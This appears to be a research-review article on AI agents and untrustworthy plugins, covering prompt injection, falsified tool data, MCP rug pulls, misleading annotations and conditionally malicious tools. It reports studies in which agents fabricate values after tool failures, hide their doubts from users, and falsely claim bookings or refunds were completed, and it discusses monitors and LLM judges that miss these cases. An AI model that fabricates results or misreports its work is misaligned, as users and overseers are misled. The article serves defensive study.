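A plugin that does something the user didn't request can still return an entirely true response, because it only has to leave the extra action out. The platform often makes such actions easier by sending the plugin too much information. Iqbal and colleagues gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, then asked it to arrange travel through a plugin called Magic. According to Magic's description, ChatGPT did not need to ask for personal information such as names or email addresses.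 ChatGPT sent all the details anyway, since they were already in the conversation. The platform could have spotted this in its own log of the request, but it could not have found out what Magic's operator did with the health information afterwards.

### Why does a defence against hidden instructions miss a false price?

Of the ways a plugin can misbehave, only a hidden instruction must leave evidence the platform can observe. The text must reach the model, and the attack succeeds only if the model then does something unusual, such as calling a hotel function while booking a flight. A defender can look for text that reads like a command or refuse any action that does not follow from the user's request.

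Both defences miss the false fare. The honest response contains "$360" and the dishonest one "$420". Neither number is a command, so a filter has nothing to remove. The agent then shows the fare and books it after the user agrees, as the user asked.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets a condition called instruction integrity, which requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. Another condition, data flow integrity, requires data passing between calls to follow rules about where it came from. The false fare satisfies both, since the user ordered the booking and the price came from the plugin that was supposed to supply it. A separate condition, tool integrity, covers what the tool itself does. The paper's example of a breach is an image generator with hidden code that steals the user's login key. A plugin that invents prices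 also violates tool integrity, and a platform can't establish that a plugin is honest by examining instructions.

Models differ greatly in how well they resist hidden instructions. In *AgentAudit* (2026), GPT-5 failed critically on an email task containing such instructions, which capped its trust score at 30, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored above 90. Later measurements of the same Claude model suggest that a high score of this kind is a poor predictor of how well a model handles false data.

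### Experiments with falsified results

Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of feeding models false data through third-party services, described in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*. They connected GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini to weather, Wikipedia and news services, and tampered with the responses before the models read them. They deleted key details, inserted extra ones, or replaced true ones with false ones. They asked the models questions and counted how often the tampering affected the answers.

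| Service (field altered) | Model | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (temperature) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 86.7% | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| Weather (temperature) | Gemini | 100% | 73.3% | 92.3% |
| Wikipedia (dates) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.6% | 30.1% | 73.6% |
| Wikipedia (dates) | Gemini | 55.8% | 33.7% | 63.8% |
| News (people, organisations, places) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.0% | 11.8% | 84.4% |
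| News (people, organisations, places) | Gemini | 80.7% | 8.2% | 70.0% |

The deletion figures are unsurprising, because a model can't report a temperature that never reached it. Substitution is the closest match to a false fare, and it worked between 64% and 92% of the time. Insertion worked less often, but some of the insertions were crude. For Wikipedia, the researchers only put "no" in front of dates. The models also resisted absurd values. When a passage on midlife crises gave the typical age as "40 to 60 1 to 60", the answer was still 40 to 60. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a temperature changed by a few degrees might succeed where a random one fails, so a modest markup on a flight might also be hard to spot.

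Both models are now obsolete, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest. Newer models do better in some settings, but by less than one might expect. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web to answer factual questions, and had another model rewrite the search results around a false answer. When the false answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models repeated it in 68.0% of cases on average. They repeated it in 36.9% of cases when it was an invented name or an implausible number, and in 12.6% when it was an answer to an unrelated question (the chancellor is "11").

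On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the plausible falsehood about half the time. One of these is the Claude model that did so well against hidden instructions. The two tests differ in almost every other respect, so the contrast is only suggestive, but we would expect it from the argument about the $420 fare.

A model that repeats a search result is usually doing its job, so Yang and colleagues also looked at questions that the models had answered correctly without searching. Those four models still switched to the false answer in 33% to 40% of such cases. A false fare is even harder for a model to reject, because the model has no answer of its own to fall back on. The 14 models also adopted false answers more readily about facts that change quickly, as air fares do.

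In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) placed a program between data analysis agents and their tools. The program altered the tools' results but left the source tables unchanged. A tool might report that store A had the highest revenue, at $450,000, when the figure belonged to store B. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, a GPT model's success rate fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. The agent could have checked the results against the source tables, which often had only five or six rows, but a customer of a dishonest travel plugin may have no source data to check.

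Whether a model accepts false data also depends on how the question is asked. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), eight of nine models accepted a false security claim from a database every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in 80% of trials. Those trials asked for a yes or no, and the models hedged more when the question was open-ended. They also mostly rejected obviously insecure code, whatever the database contained.

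*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, the newest model in these studies. Bronder asked the model for an item's colour code and let it decline to answer. When a tool result contained a wrong code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. In a separate run, the model could call an independent checking tool. It did so in all 144 conversations and never adopted the wrong code. That run used different instructions and a checker that always returned the truth, so it can't show how much the checker alone contributed. The result does fit the earlier point that the traveller's best hope is a second source, such as the airline.

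All of these researchers falsified the results themselves, and none caught a real plugin doing it. They tested only lookups, so we cannot infer from the figures how often a model would accept a false report of a booking.

### What a plugin declares about itself

Platforms choose plugins by descriptions that the developers write, and under MCP the host usually shows the model every function that a server lists, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out. The host can use a certificate to check that it has reached the right web address, but a dishonest developer can get a valid certificate for their own address.

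*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines servers whose code does not match their descriptions, and recommends that developers disclose side functions, external data flows and anything that alters data. An honest developer can fail to do so by forgetting to update the description, and this may affect the user in the same way as a lie.

MCP's annotations, which are only hints, have the same weakness. Two of them matter for the flight:

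- A "read-only" mark means that a function changes nothing. If a harness skips the confirmation prompt for such functions, a plugin that falsely marks its booking function as read-only can sell a ticket without the user's approval.
- An "idempotent" mark means that repeating a call has no further effect. A harness that believes a false one may resend a booking after a timeout and buy a second seat.

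*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that web pages offer to agents, treats the read-only mark as one of the fields an attacker can set to influence a model's choice. Many developers don't supply such hints. Of 1,856 MCP tools examined in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 had annotations and 234 had an output schema. The sensible policy is to treat an unmarked function as one that can change things, and to relax this only for plugins the platform trusts on other grounds.

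### A plugin can change after approval

A plugin's description may be accurate when someone checks it and change later. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes the "rug pull", in which an operator runs a well-behaved server until users trust it, then adds malicious instructions to its description. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way for a client to verify that a server is still the one it approved. The catalogue recommends that operators sign their descriptions, that clients store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved definition, and that someone keep a permanent log of changes.

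A stored hash would catch a change in a plugin's wording but not a change in the code behind it, and a remote plugin's code runs on a computer that the platform can't inspect. In 2023, OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but developers hosted the plugins themselves, so OpenAI could not see changes to their code. Iqbal and colleagues proposed that platforms host the code instead, as app stores do, so that they could review every update. This would help with a currency converter, but a flight plugin would still have to fetch its fares from somewhere else. *MCP-38* adds that a program can load new parts from an outside address while it runs.

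A plugin may pass a trial and later do harm without its operator changing anything. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and do harm only when the final call meets a hidden condition. For example, a travel plugin could book test flights correctly and add a fee only to orders above $1,000 where nobody has requested an itemised receipt. Three trial bookings at $420 each would not reveal the fee.

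Yan and colleagues built a detector that scores the final call in light of the trial calls, using signs such as mismatched identifiers, warnings and disabled safety settings. Its best version let through 4.2% of the malicious calls in their benchmark and blocked 5.0% of the harmless ones. Malicious calls are probably rare in practice, however, and if one call in a thousand were malicious, about 98% of the calls the detector blocked would be harmless. It did considerably worse on kinds of task that were not in its training data.

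### What review, sandboxes and permissions can limit

A review before listing can catch problems visible in the plugin's documents, such as duplicate names, commands to the model, demands for data that the service does not need, and functions with no stated purpose. OpenAI's early reviews missed some of these problems. Iqbal and colleagues found a plugin that charged users money and another that put instructions for ChatGPT in its responses, both against the rules of the time, and they cite a report that a single person reviewed every plugin. A more careful reviewer could also make test bookings and compare the plugin's fares with the airline's, but this would show only that the plugin was honest with that reviewer at the time of the test.

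A sandbox restricts what a program can reach. It can block a plugin that runs on the user's own machine from accessing files and passwords. The platform can't put a sandbox around a remote server, but it can isolate what the server sends. In 2023 all of a user's ChatGPT plugins shared one conversation, so text from one could affect calls to another. Rehberger recommended separating them, as did Iqbal and colleagues. If the model that reads the flight results can't call the hotel function, an instruction hidden in those results can't make it book a hotel. Isolation doesn't stop a false fare, because it has to let fares through.

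Permissions reduce the damage a bad plugin can do, but they don't make its responses more truthful. The platform could give the travel plugin a single-use payment card with a $420 limit. This would prevent the plugin from charging the card again or using it to enroll the user in a paid loyalty scheme, but the plugin could still take the $420 and book nothing. The platform could also withhold the user's email and medical history, which it failed to do with Magic.

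The platform can't withhold all personal data from a plugin that books flights, because an airline needs the passenger's name and often a passport number. Once the plugin has these, the platform has no technical means of stopping the operator from selling them, and can rely only on law, contract and the operator's concern for its reputation.

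## What do models do with wrong or missing results?

An agent that gets a bad result from a dishonest or broken plugin can retry the call, look for the answer elsewhere, tell the user that something went wrong, or carry on as if the result were good.

### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, an early study of how models handle wrong tool results, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and showed five models false answers presented as a calculator's output. They made the answers false by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. The models could do much of this arithmetic unaided, but they tended to copy the calculator's answer and make up a justification for it. They were far less accurate than they were with no calculator.

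A warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. Models were also better at spotting a wrong answer than at replacing it. When they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, GPT-4 judged correctly 96% of the time without a warning. But the warning made the smaller models reject many correct results too.

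The models rejected a false answer more often when its characters differed greatly from those of the true answer. The size of the numerical error mattered much less.

Arithmetic is an easy test, because a model can estimate 9 × 27 itself, which it can't do for an air fare.

### Invented answers after a tool fails

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a more realistic test. The agents had eight tools for working with real files and databases, a command line and a local web server. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and more than one way to reach it, and made one tool fail during each task. The nine types of fault included timeouts, denied permissions, locked databases and results with missing data.

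Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the true one and graded it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. An honest failure means the agent reported the data as unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
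| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |

DeepSeek and Claude Haiku succeeded about equally often, but Claude Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A customer who compared the two only by success rate would miss this difference.

In one run, an agent had to report a company's total revenue. The tool returned half of the rows, and the agent added them correctly and reported $32,000. The true total was $48,750, but nothing in the agent's answer would have made a reader suspicious.

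The type of fault also made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated but plausible data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

A denied permission almost always stopped the agents from finding the answer, but they usually admitted that they hadn't found it. Truncated data lowered their success rate less, but it led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs.

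Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does, but by their figures the fault type accounts for only about 6% of the variation and the model for about 4%. Most of the variation depends on something else, perhaps the task. The 38.3% fabrication rate for truncated data may also be too low. In 101 of the 324 runs meant to have truncated data, the fault either never occurred or had nothing to cut. If every fabrication came from the other 223 runs, the rate among them would be about 56%.

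### How does the false answer come about?

Kaynar and colleagues propose that the agent accepts faulty data at first contact and builds its answer on that data without retrying or mentioning a problem, rather than making things up after several failed attempts. They call this silent ingestion.

Their evidence from retries is mixed. When a fault truncated or garbled the data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, which suggests that they saw nothing wrong. The researchers also report that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call no more than once, and in 7.0% when they retried it three times or more. But a truncated result never visibly fails, so every run with truncated data is counted in the low-retry group and raises that group's fabrication rate. For denied permissions and login errors alone, agents fabricated in 11% to 15%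 of runs, however often they retried.

A separate experiment gives much better evidence that what a tool returns affects how often agents fabricate. The researchers varied only the returned content and kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they got misleading partial data, 19.8% when they got a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they got an explicit denial. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs after partial data and 0% after a denial. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, fabricated nearly as often after a denial (33%) as after partial data (37%), so it apparently needed little data from the tool to fabricate an answer.

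An honest service that is working properly can still return partial data, because some public APIs silently shorten a page of results. If a search for flights to Lisbon returns only ten of fifty fares, an agent that treats those ten as the full list will present the cheapest of them as the cheapest flight.

### Can reasoning or supervision prevent it?

Kaynar and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes to the agents:

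| Condition | Correct, all faults | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, truncated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Instruction to be honest | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| Monitor without its check for drift | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |

When the agents did not write out their reasoning, they succeeded just as often but fabricated more. Writing it out apparently let them note that a result looked incomplete before they used it.

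The honesty instruction required agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value that no tool had returned. It reduced fabrication after denied permissions from 15% to 6%, but did not reduce it when data was truncated, where an agent that treats the partial data as complete does not detect that it is inventing anything.

The Monitor is a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that supervises the agent. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each further step and can send the agent a correction. It also tests the final answer. Ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in any tool's output, and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. The model itself checks only for drift, where the agent answers a different question from the one the user asked. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

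The researchers had good reason to use code. An early version instead asked the model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

Overall, the Monitor was the most effective remedy tested, though it made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run and lowered Claude Haiku's accuracy by 5.7 points. It was also a stronger model than any of the agents, so some of the gain may come from better advice rather than checking.

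The Monitor helped least with truncated data. It starts supervising after an error, and truncated data don't cause one, so it never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Its code would also have approved the $32,000, which is the sum of the rows the agent received.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different set of automatic checks, which flagged 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 within plausible text.

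### When does a model admit that a tool failed?

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied a simpler situation, in which an agent needs one value and its only tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions across 16 fictional company systems, such as banking, stock control and flights. A typical question asks for the balance of a numbered account. They forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned one of eight kinds of failure. They based their main results on the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer, according to its description.

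They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the payload didn't support, or if it refused with a false excuse, such as a company policy that doesn't exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.1% of cases under a typical business prompt, which told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. That average hides an enormous spread:

| What the tool returned | Status in the response | Dishonest answers |
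|---|---|---|
| The word "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date data | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response that breaks off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

When the response had the status "error", the model always reported the failure honestly. It was dishonest only when it had to work out from the content that a supposedly successful call had failed.

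Some of this dishonesty is fairly harmless. The researchers counted it as fabrication when the model passed on the unusable content as its answer, so the table does not distinguish "your balance is [REDACTED]" from an invented balance of $4,182.30. The invented balance is much worse, because a customer who reads "[REDACTED]" will at least know that something is wrong.

Sethi and colleagues also read the standing instructions that come with nine frameworks, the software kits with which developers build agents. None of the nine tells the model what to do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result. When the researchers ran three of these prompts, 24.7% of answers were dishonest with CrewAI's, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents'. (They tested the first two under a different procedure, so the ranking may not mean much.)

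Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% by instructing the model to write a status line before its answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The instruction lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. An instruction to verify the result, without a status line, reduced dishonest answers only to 6.5%. The researchers think the status line works because it allows the model to do something other than answer, whereas the other prompts required an answer.

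The instruction also helped when the researchers added it to the three frameworks' prompts, though between 3.6% and 6.1% of answers were still dishonest. A platform can read the status line with a simple text search. When the model wrote FAILED, the answer below it was honest more than 99% of the time.

A serious gap in these results is that every payload in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model discard a usable fare. The main results also come from one fairly old model and were graded by a larger model of the same family. Three other models, tested under fewer prompts, showed the same general pattern.

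### Why did one prompt work when another failed?

Kaynar and colleagues found that an honesty instruction did not help with truncated data, while Sethi and colleagues almost eliminated dishonest answers with a few lines of text. The two groups use "truncated" differently, which explains most of the disagreement. In Sethi's benchmark, the response breaks off before the value, so a model that looks for the value will see that it is missing. The response in Kaynar's contains real rows in good order, and nothing in it shows that others are missing.

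A prompt can therefore help when the response contains a sign of failure that the model can recognise. The honesty instruction worked in those cases, as the figures for denied permissions show. Nobody has tested the status line on Kaynar's tasks, but it would probably not have prevented the $32,000 answer, because the model would have taken the result as correct and written "OK".

The studies' results also differ for explicit errors. Kaynar's agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs after a denied permission, while Sethi's model never did so after a server error or a timeout. Kaynar's weaker models may explain part of the difference. Kaynar's agents also had seven other tools and data from other steps to construct an answer from, whereas Sethi's model had only an error message.

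Prompts help less when the false value looks normal. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of the models in their study. With the original prompt, the models adopted a plausible falsehood from search results in 75.4% of cases. Telling them to check conflicting results with further calls reduced this to 70.0%, and telling them to compare results with their prior knowledge reduced it to 67.6%. The comparison instruction also reduced accuracy with correct search results, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labeling the results as low-reliability had about the same effect as the instruction to check.

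*MemToC* (2026) found a similar trade-off. It tested three prompting strategies on four models, and most combinations helped the models keep their own correct answer when a tool contradicted it. But every strategy also made every model less likely to withhold an answer when a tool error meant it should.

### Noticing an error and telling the user about it

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured separately whether agents notice a fault, change course and recover. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in settings such as travel booking and share trading, and Kraishan introduced one fault in most of the 1,920 trials. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time, but a plausible wrong value only 58.8%. They also reported problems 26.8% of the time when the call had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how well they can tell a wrong value from a right one.

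Telling two of the models to check every result against what they expected made no difference. They noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' finding that a warning helped. Kraishan suggests that judging a single result on request is easier than noticing an anomaly while carrying out a longer plan.

Kraishan could count only the problems that agents mentioned, so an agent that noticed a wrong value and said nothing was counted as not having noticed. Yang and colleagues found that models often notice errors without reporting them. They examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where the models had repeated a false result from a code executor, a tool that runs calculations. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of those cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%.

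Users rarely hear about these doubts. Across Yang and colleagues' search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content carried a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer, wrote most of those warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%. *MemToC* found no acknowledgement of a conflict in a sample of 120 answers.

Platforms might be able to catch false calculation results by reading the model's reasoning, because the model can produce a figure of its own. Yang and colleagues could also tell true results from false ones almost perfectly from three models' internal activity after a calculation. Reading the reasoning seems less reliable for search results, where the two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in only 50% to 59% of the cases in which they repeated a falsehood.

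### Do more capable models make fewer of these mistakes?

Larger models usually do somewhat better. Yang and colleagues gave pairs of models from the same family false results from three tools: web search, a code executor, and another model that summarised documents. The table shows how often each model adopted a plausible falsehood, with the smaller model's rate first.

| Models compared | Search | Summaries | Calculations |
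|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | 82%, 76% | 42%, 39% | 52%, 38% |
| Gemma 4, 12B and 31B | 79%, 66% | 61%, 23% | 21%, 20% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 81%, 77% | 55%, 29% | 55%, 58% |
| GPT-5.4, nano and mini | 83%, 72% | 41%, 24% | 60%, 49% |

The larger model did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but often only slightly. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93% of the arithmetic problems without a tool and still adopted about half of the false results. Greater capability has reduced this problem, but even the frontier models in that study repeated about half of the plausible falsehoods.

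Wang and Vemuri (2026) make a more pessimistic claim in the title of *When the Tool Decides*, that stronger models defer more to their tools. The claim concerns one specialised kind of tool, the graph neural network, which makes predictions from data about connected things. A stronger model might reasonably rely on an expert tool it can't replace, but Yang and colleagues' figures don't support a general rule that stronger models defer more.

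There is conflicting evidence on reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they answer. In Kraishan's trials, they noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, and the gap was largest for Qwen. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen models less likely to adopt false results from all three tools. Both findings may be true, since a reasoning model may express doubts only in its private deliberation, where Kraishan's method would miss them. Kraishan's reasoning models also changed course after a fault more often than the ordinary models, but they recovered no more often.

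Even a model that knows a great deal can do worse with a bad tool than with none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required several facts and scored their answers from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct search results, 52.7 when its searches returned no evidence, and 2.8 when they kept returning passages from the wrong pages. Some of that drop may come from agents admitting they couldn't find the answer, which also scores zero. A smaller model recovered most of its performance when only the early results were wrong, which suggests that a second, better source can correct the errors if the agent keeps looking.

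Training models to be more suspicious of tools could easily make them trust tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined models that solve maths problems with tools. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's result, and in more than half of those conflicts the model went with its own reasoning. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) also found models biased towards their memory in some conditions and towards the tool in others.

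Models seem especially prone to ignoring tool results about prices. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni gave 19 models tool results that contradicted what they were likely to remember, and counted how often they ignored the tool. Excluding two models that called tools indiscriminately, the median rate was 0.7% for cybersecurity and 12.2% for finance, which included questions about share prices. A travel assistant that did the same would sometimes reject the plugin's correct fare and quote one from its training data.

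## How often are agents wrong about what their actions did?

Travellers can look up a quoted fare if they doubt it, but they will probably close the chat once they read "your flight is booked." If that claim is a false success, meaning no booking was made, they may not find out until they get to the airport.

Measuring how often agents are wrong about what their actions did requires tasks with a known outcome. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses public results from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In each run, a simulated customer asks for something such as a flight change or a refund, and the agent can read and change records through tools. A program then compares the final records with those the task required, and the run passes only if they match.

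Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message. A failure counted as a false success if the agent claimed to have completed the task, as an honest failure if it admitted failing or handed the customer to a human, and as ambiguous if it did both or neither.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success (share of failures) | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
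|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

Agents falsely claimed success in 616 runs, which is 36% of the failures but only about 6% of all runs. A customer would care more about how often a claim of success is false. If every successful run ended with such a claim, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%. The same calculation gives about 11% for the airline and 12% for the shop. The true rates are higher if some successful runs ended without a claim.

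### What counts as a false success here?

Advani labelled the closing messages by searching for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" count as claims of completion, and "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed" as admissions. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases, so the phrases identify claims of completion fairly well. The labels don't show which part of a claim was false.

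An agent can report a false success even when its action took place. Suppose a traveller asks to move a flight to 3 May, and the agent moves it to 4 May and replies "your reservation has been updated". The run fails because the records don't match, and the closing phrase makes it a false success, although the reservation did change. An agent that cancels a ticket against the airline's rules and truthfully reports the cancellation would get the same label. The label also covers one of Advani's own examples, in which an agent announces a refund of $686 that the database has no record of. Grouping these cases is reasonable for counting tasks that agents wrongly presented as done, but it would be a mistake to read the 616 as actions that never took place.

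The count may also be too low, because some of the 361 ambiguous failures could be false successes. If they all were, false successes would rise from about 6% to about 10% of all runs.

The benchmark's tools act on simulated records that the benchmark controls, so none of the 616 cases comes from a plugin returning false information about a booking. The benchmark is also not designed to reproduce lost replies or bookings that appear late. A platform that calls real plugins would face those problems as well as the agent's own mistakes.

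### Why was telecom so different?

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the customer can also act and can check the result independently, for example by seeing whether a phone works after a repair. Advani suggests that the customer's involvement might make false success less common, but treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain and had only 15 cases.

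Agents also failed only 11% of telecom tasks, compared with 22% in the other two domains. Telecom tasks include troubleshooting devices, and a troubleshooting session that runs out of steps may lead more naturally to a handover to a human, which counts as honest. The search phrases suit refunds, bookings and orders better than repairs, and none would match "Your mobile data should work now." That mismatch can't explain the whole gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure was really a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half of the airline's.

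### Differences between models

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The share was 30–35% for the two Claude models and 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. Because these are shares of failures, a model that rarely fails could mislead few customers even with a high share.

Advani found that the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue in its reasoning that an action should have worked, then report that it had, without checking the records. This is only one model, and the evidence on whether reasoning helps agents notice faulty data was already mixed.

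Advani found an even higher rate, 71%, in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as payments and shopping. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database field, which avoids the problem with closing phrases. Two of the four agent designs always recorded success when they finished, so Advani left them out. The other two recorded success 2,014 times and were wrong in 1,425 of them. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

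### Can another model spot a false success from the transcript?

Developers often monitor agents with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges on a sample of about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge gave a verdict and its confidence, and Advani converted both into a suspicion score. For example, a verdict of "completed" with confidence 0.9 became a score of 0.1.

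The performance measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | All the agent's messages removed | Task specification added |
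|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

Two other prompts, a checklist and an instruction to go through the transcript step by step, did no better. The highest score in any condition was 0.640.

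Advani blames the agents' confident language, and there is good evidence that it affects the judges. Among failed runs, the judges tended to give honest failures higher suspicion scores than false successes, with an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.30. A judge that recognised both as failures would score about 0.5.

Removing the closing message raised the judges' best score only from 0.576 to 0.640, so confident language can't be the main problem. The judges more likely struggle because many transcripts contain no visible error. For example, if an agent moves a flight to 4 May, the tool reports success, and the judge has to notice that the customer wanted 3 May or that the airline's rules forbid the change.

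Three of the judges did poorly even though they received the task specification, which listed the expected actions and should have made judging much easier. Missing information therefore doesn't explain everything either. The judges may have been too weak, since four of the five are older than any of the agents they judged. Newer models might do better.

Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but the test can't support that conclusion. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task in each of 200 runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. The agent had failed in every run, so a judge that correctly answered "no" with equal confidence each time would score 0.5.

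Judges seem to do better with narrow questions. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested how agents handle private data in 12 everyday tasks. For each task, a judge that could see the agent's tool calls assessed 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. In one run, an agent told a new employee in an email that the staff handbook was attached. The judge checked the call that sent the email, found no attachment and marked the criterion as unmet. Baek and colleagues report that the judge could generally identify such cases, but they give no rate.

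The missing attachment was visible in the platform's own log. The judge would have had no reason to object if the email tool had accepted the handbook and then lost it.

### What simple text classifiers can tell an operator

Advani got much better results from ordinary text classifiers. These programs count the words and two-word phrases in a transcript, give more weight to unusual ones, and learn from labelled runs which of them are typical of false success. On tasks outside the training data, two such classifiers scored 0.83 and 0.85. One took about a millisecond per transcript, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

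Suppose an operator has 10,000 conversations that look successful, and 700 of them are false successes, roughly the proportion in Advani's data. The classifier could pick out the 1,000 most suspicious. At the accuracy Advani measured, about 500 of these would be false successes and 500 would be false alarms. The other 200 false successes would remain among the 9,000 unchecked conversations.

The paper reports that, at the same flag rate, the best judge has a higher precision than the classifier, 58% against 50%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are false successes. The two figures aren't comparable because the samples contained different proportions of false successes. The paper's numbers imply that they made up nearly half of the judge's sample and about 7% of the classifier's. On the classifier's mix of runs, only about 11% of the judge's flags would be correct.

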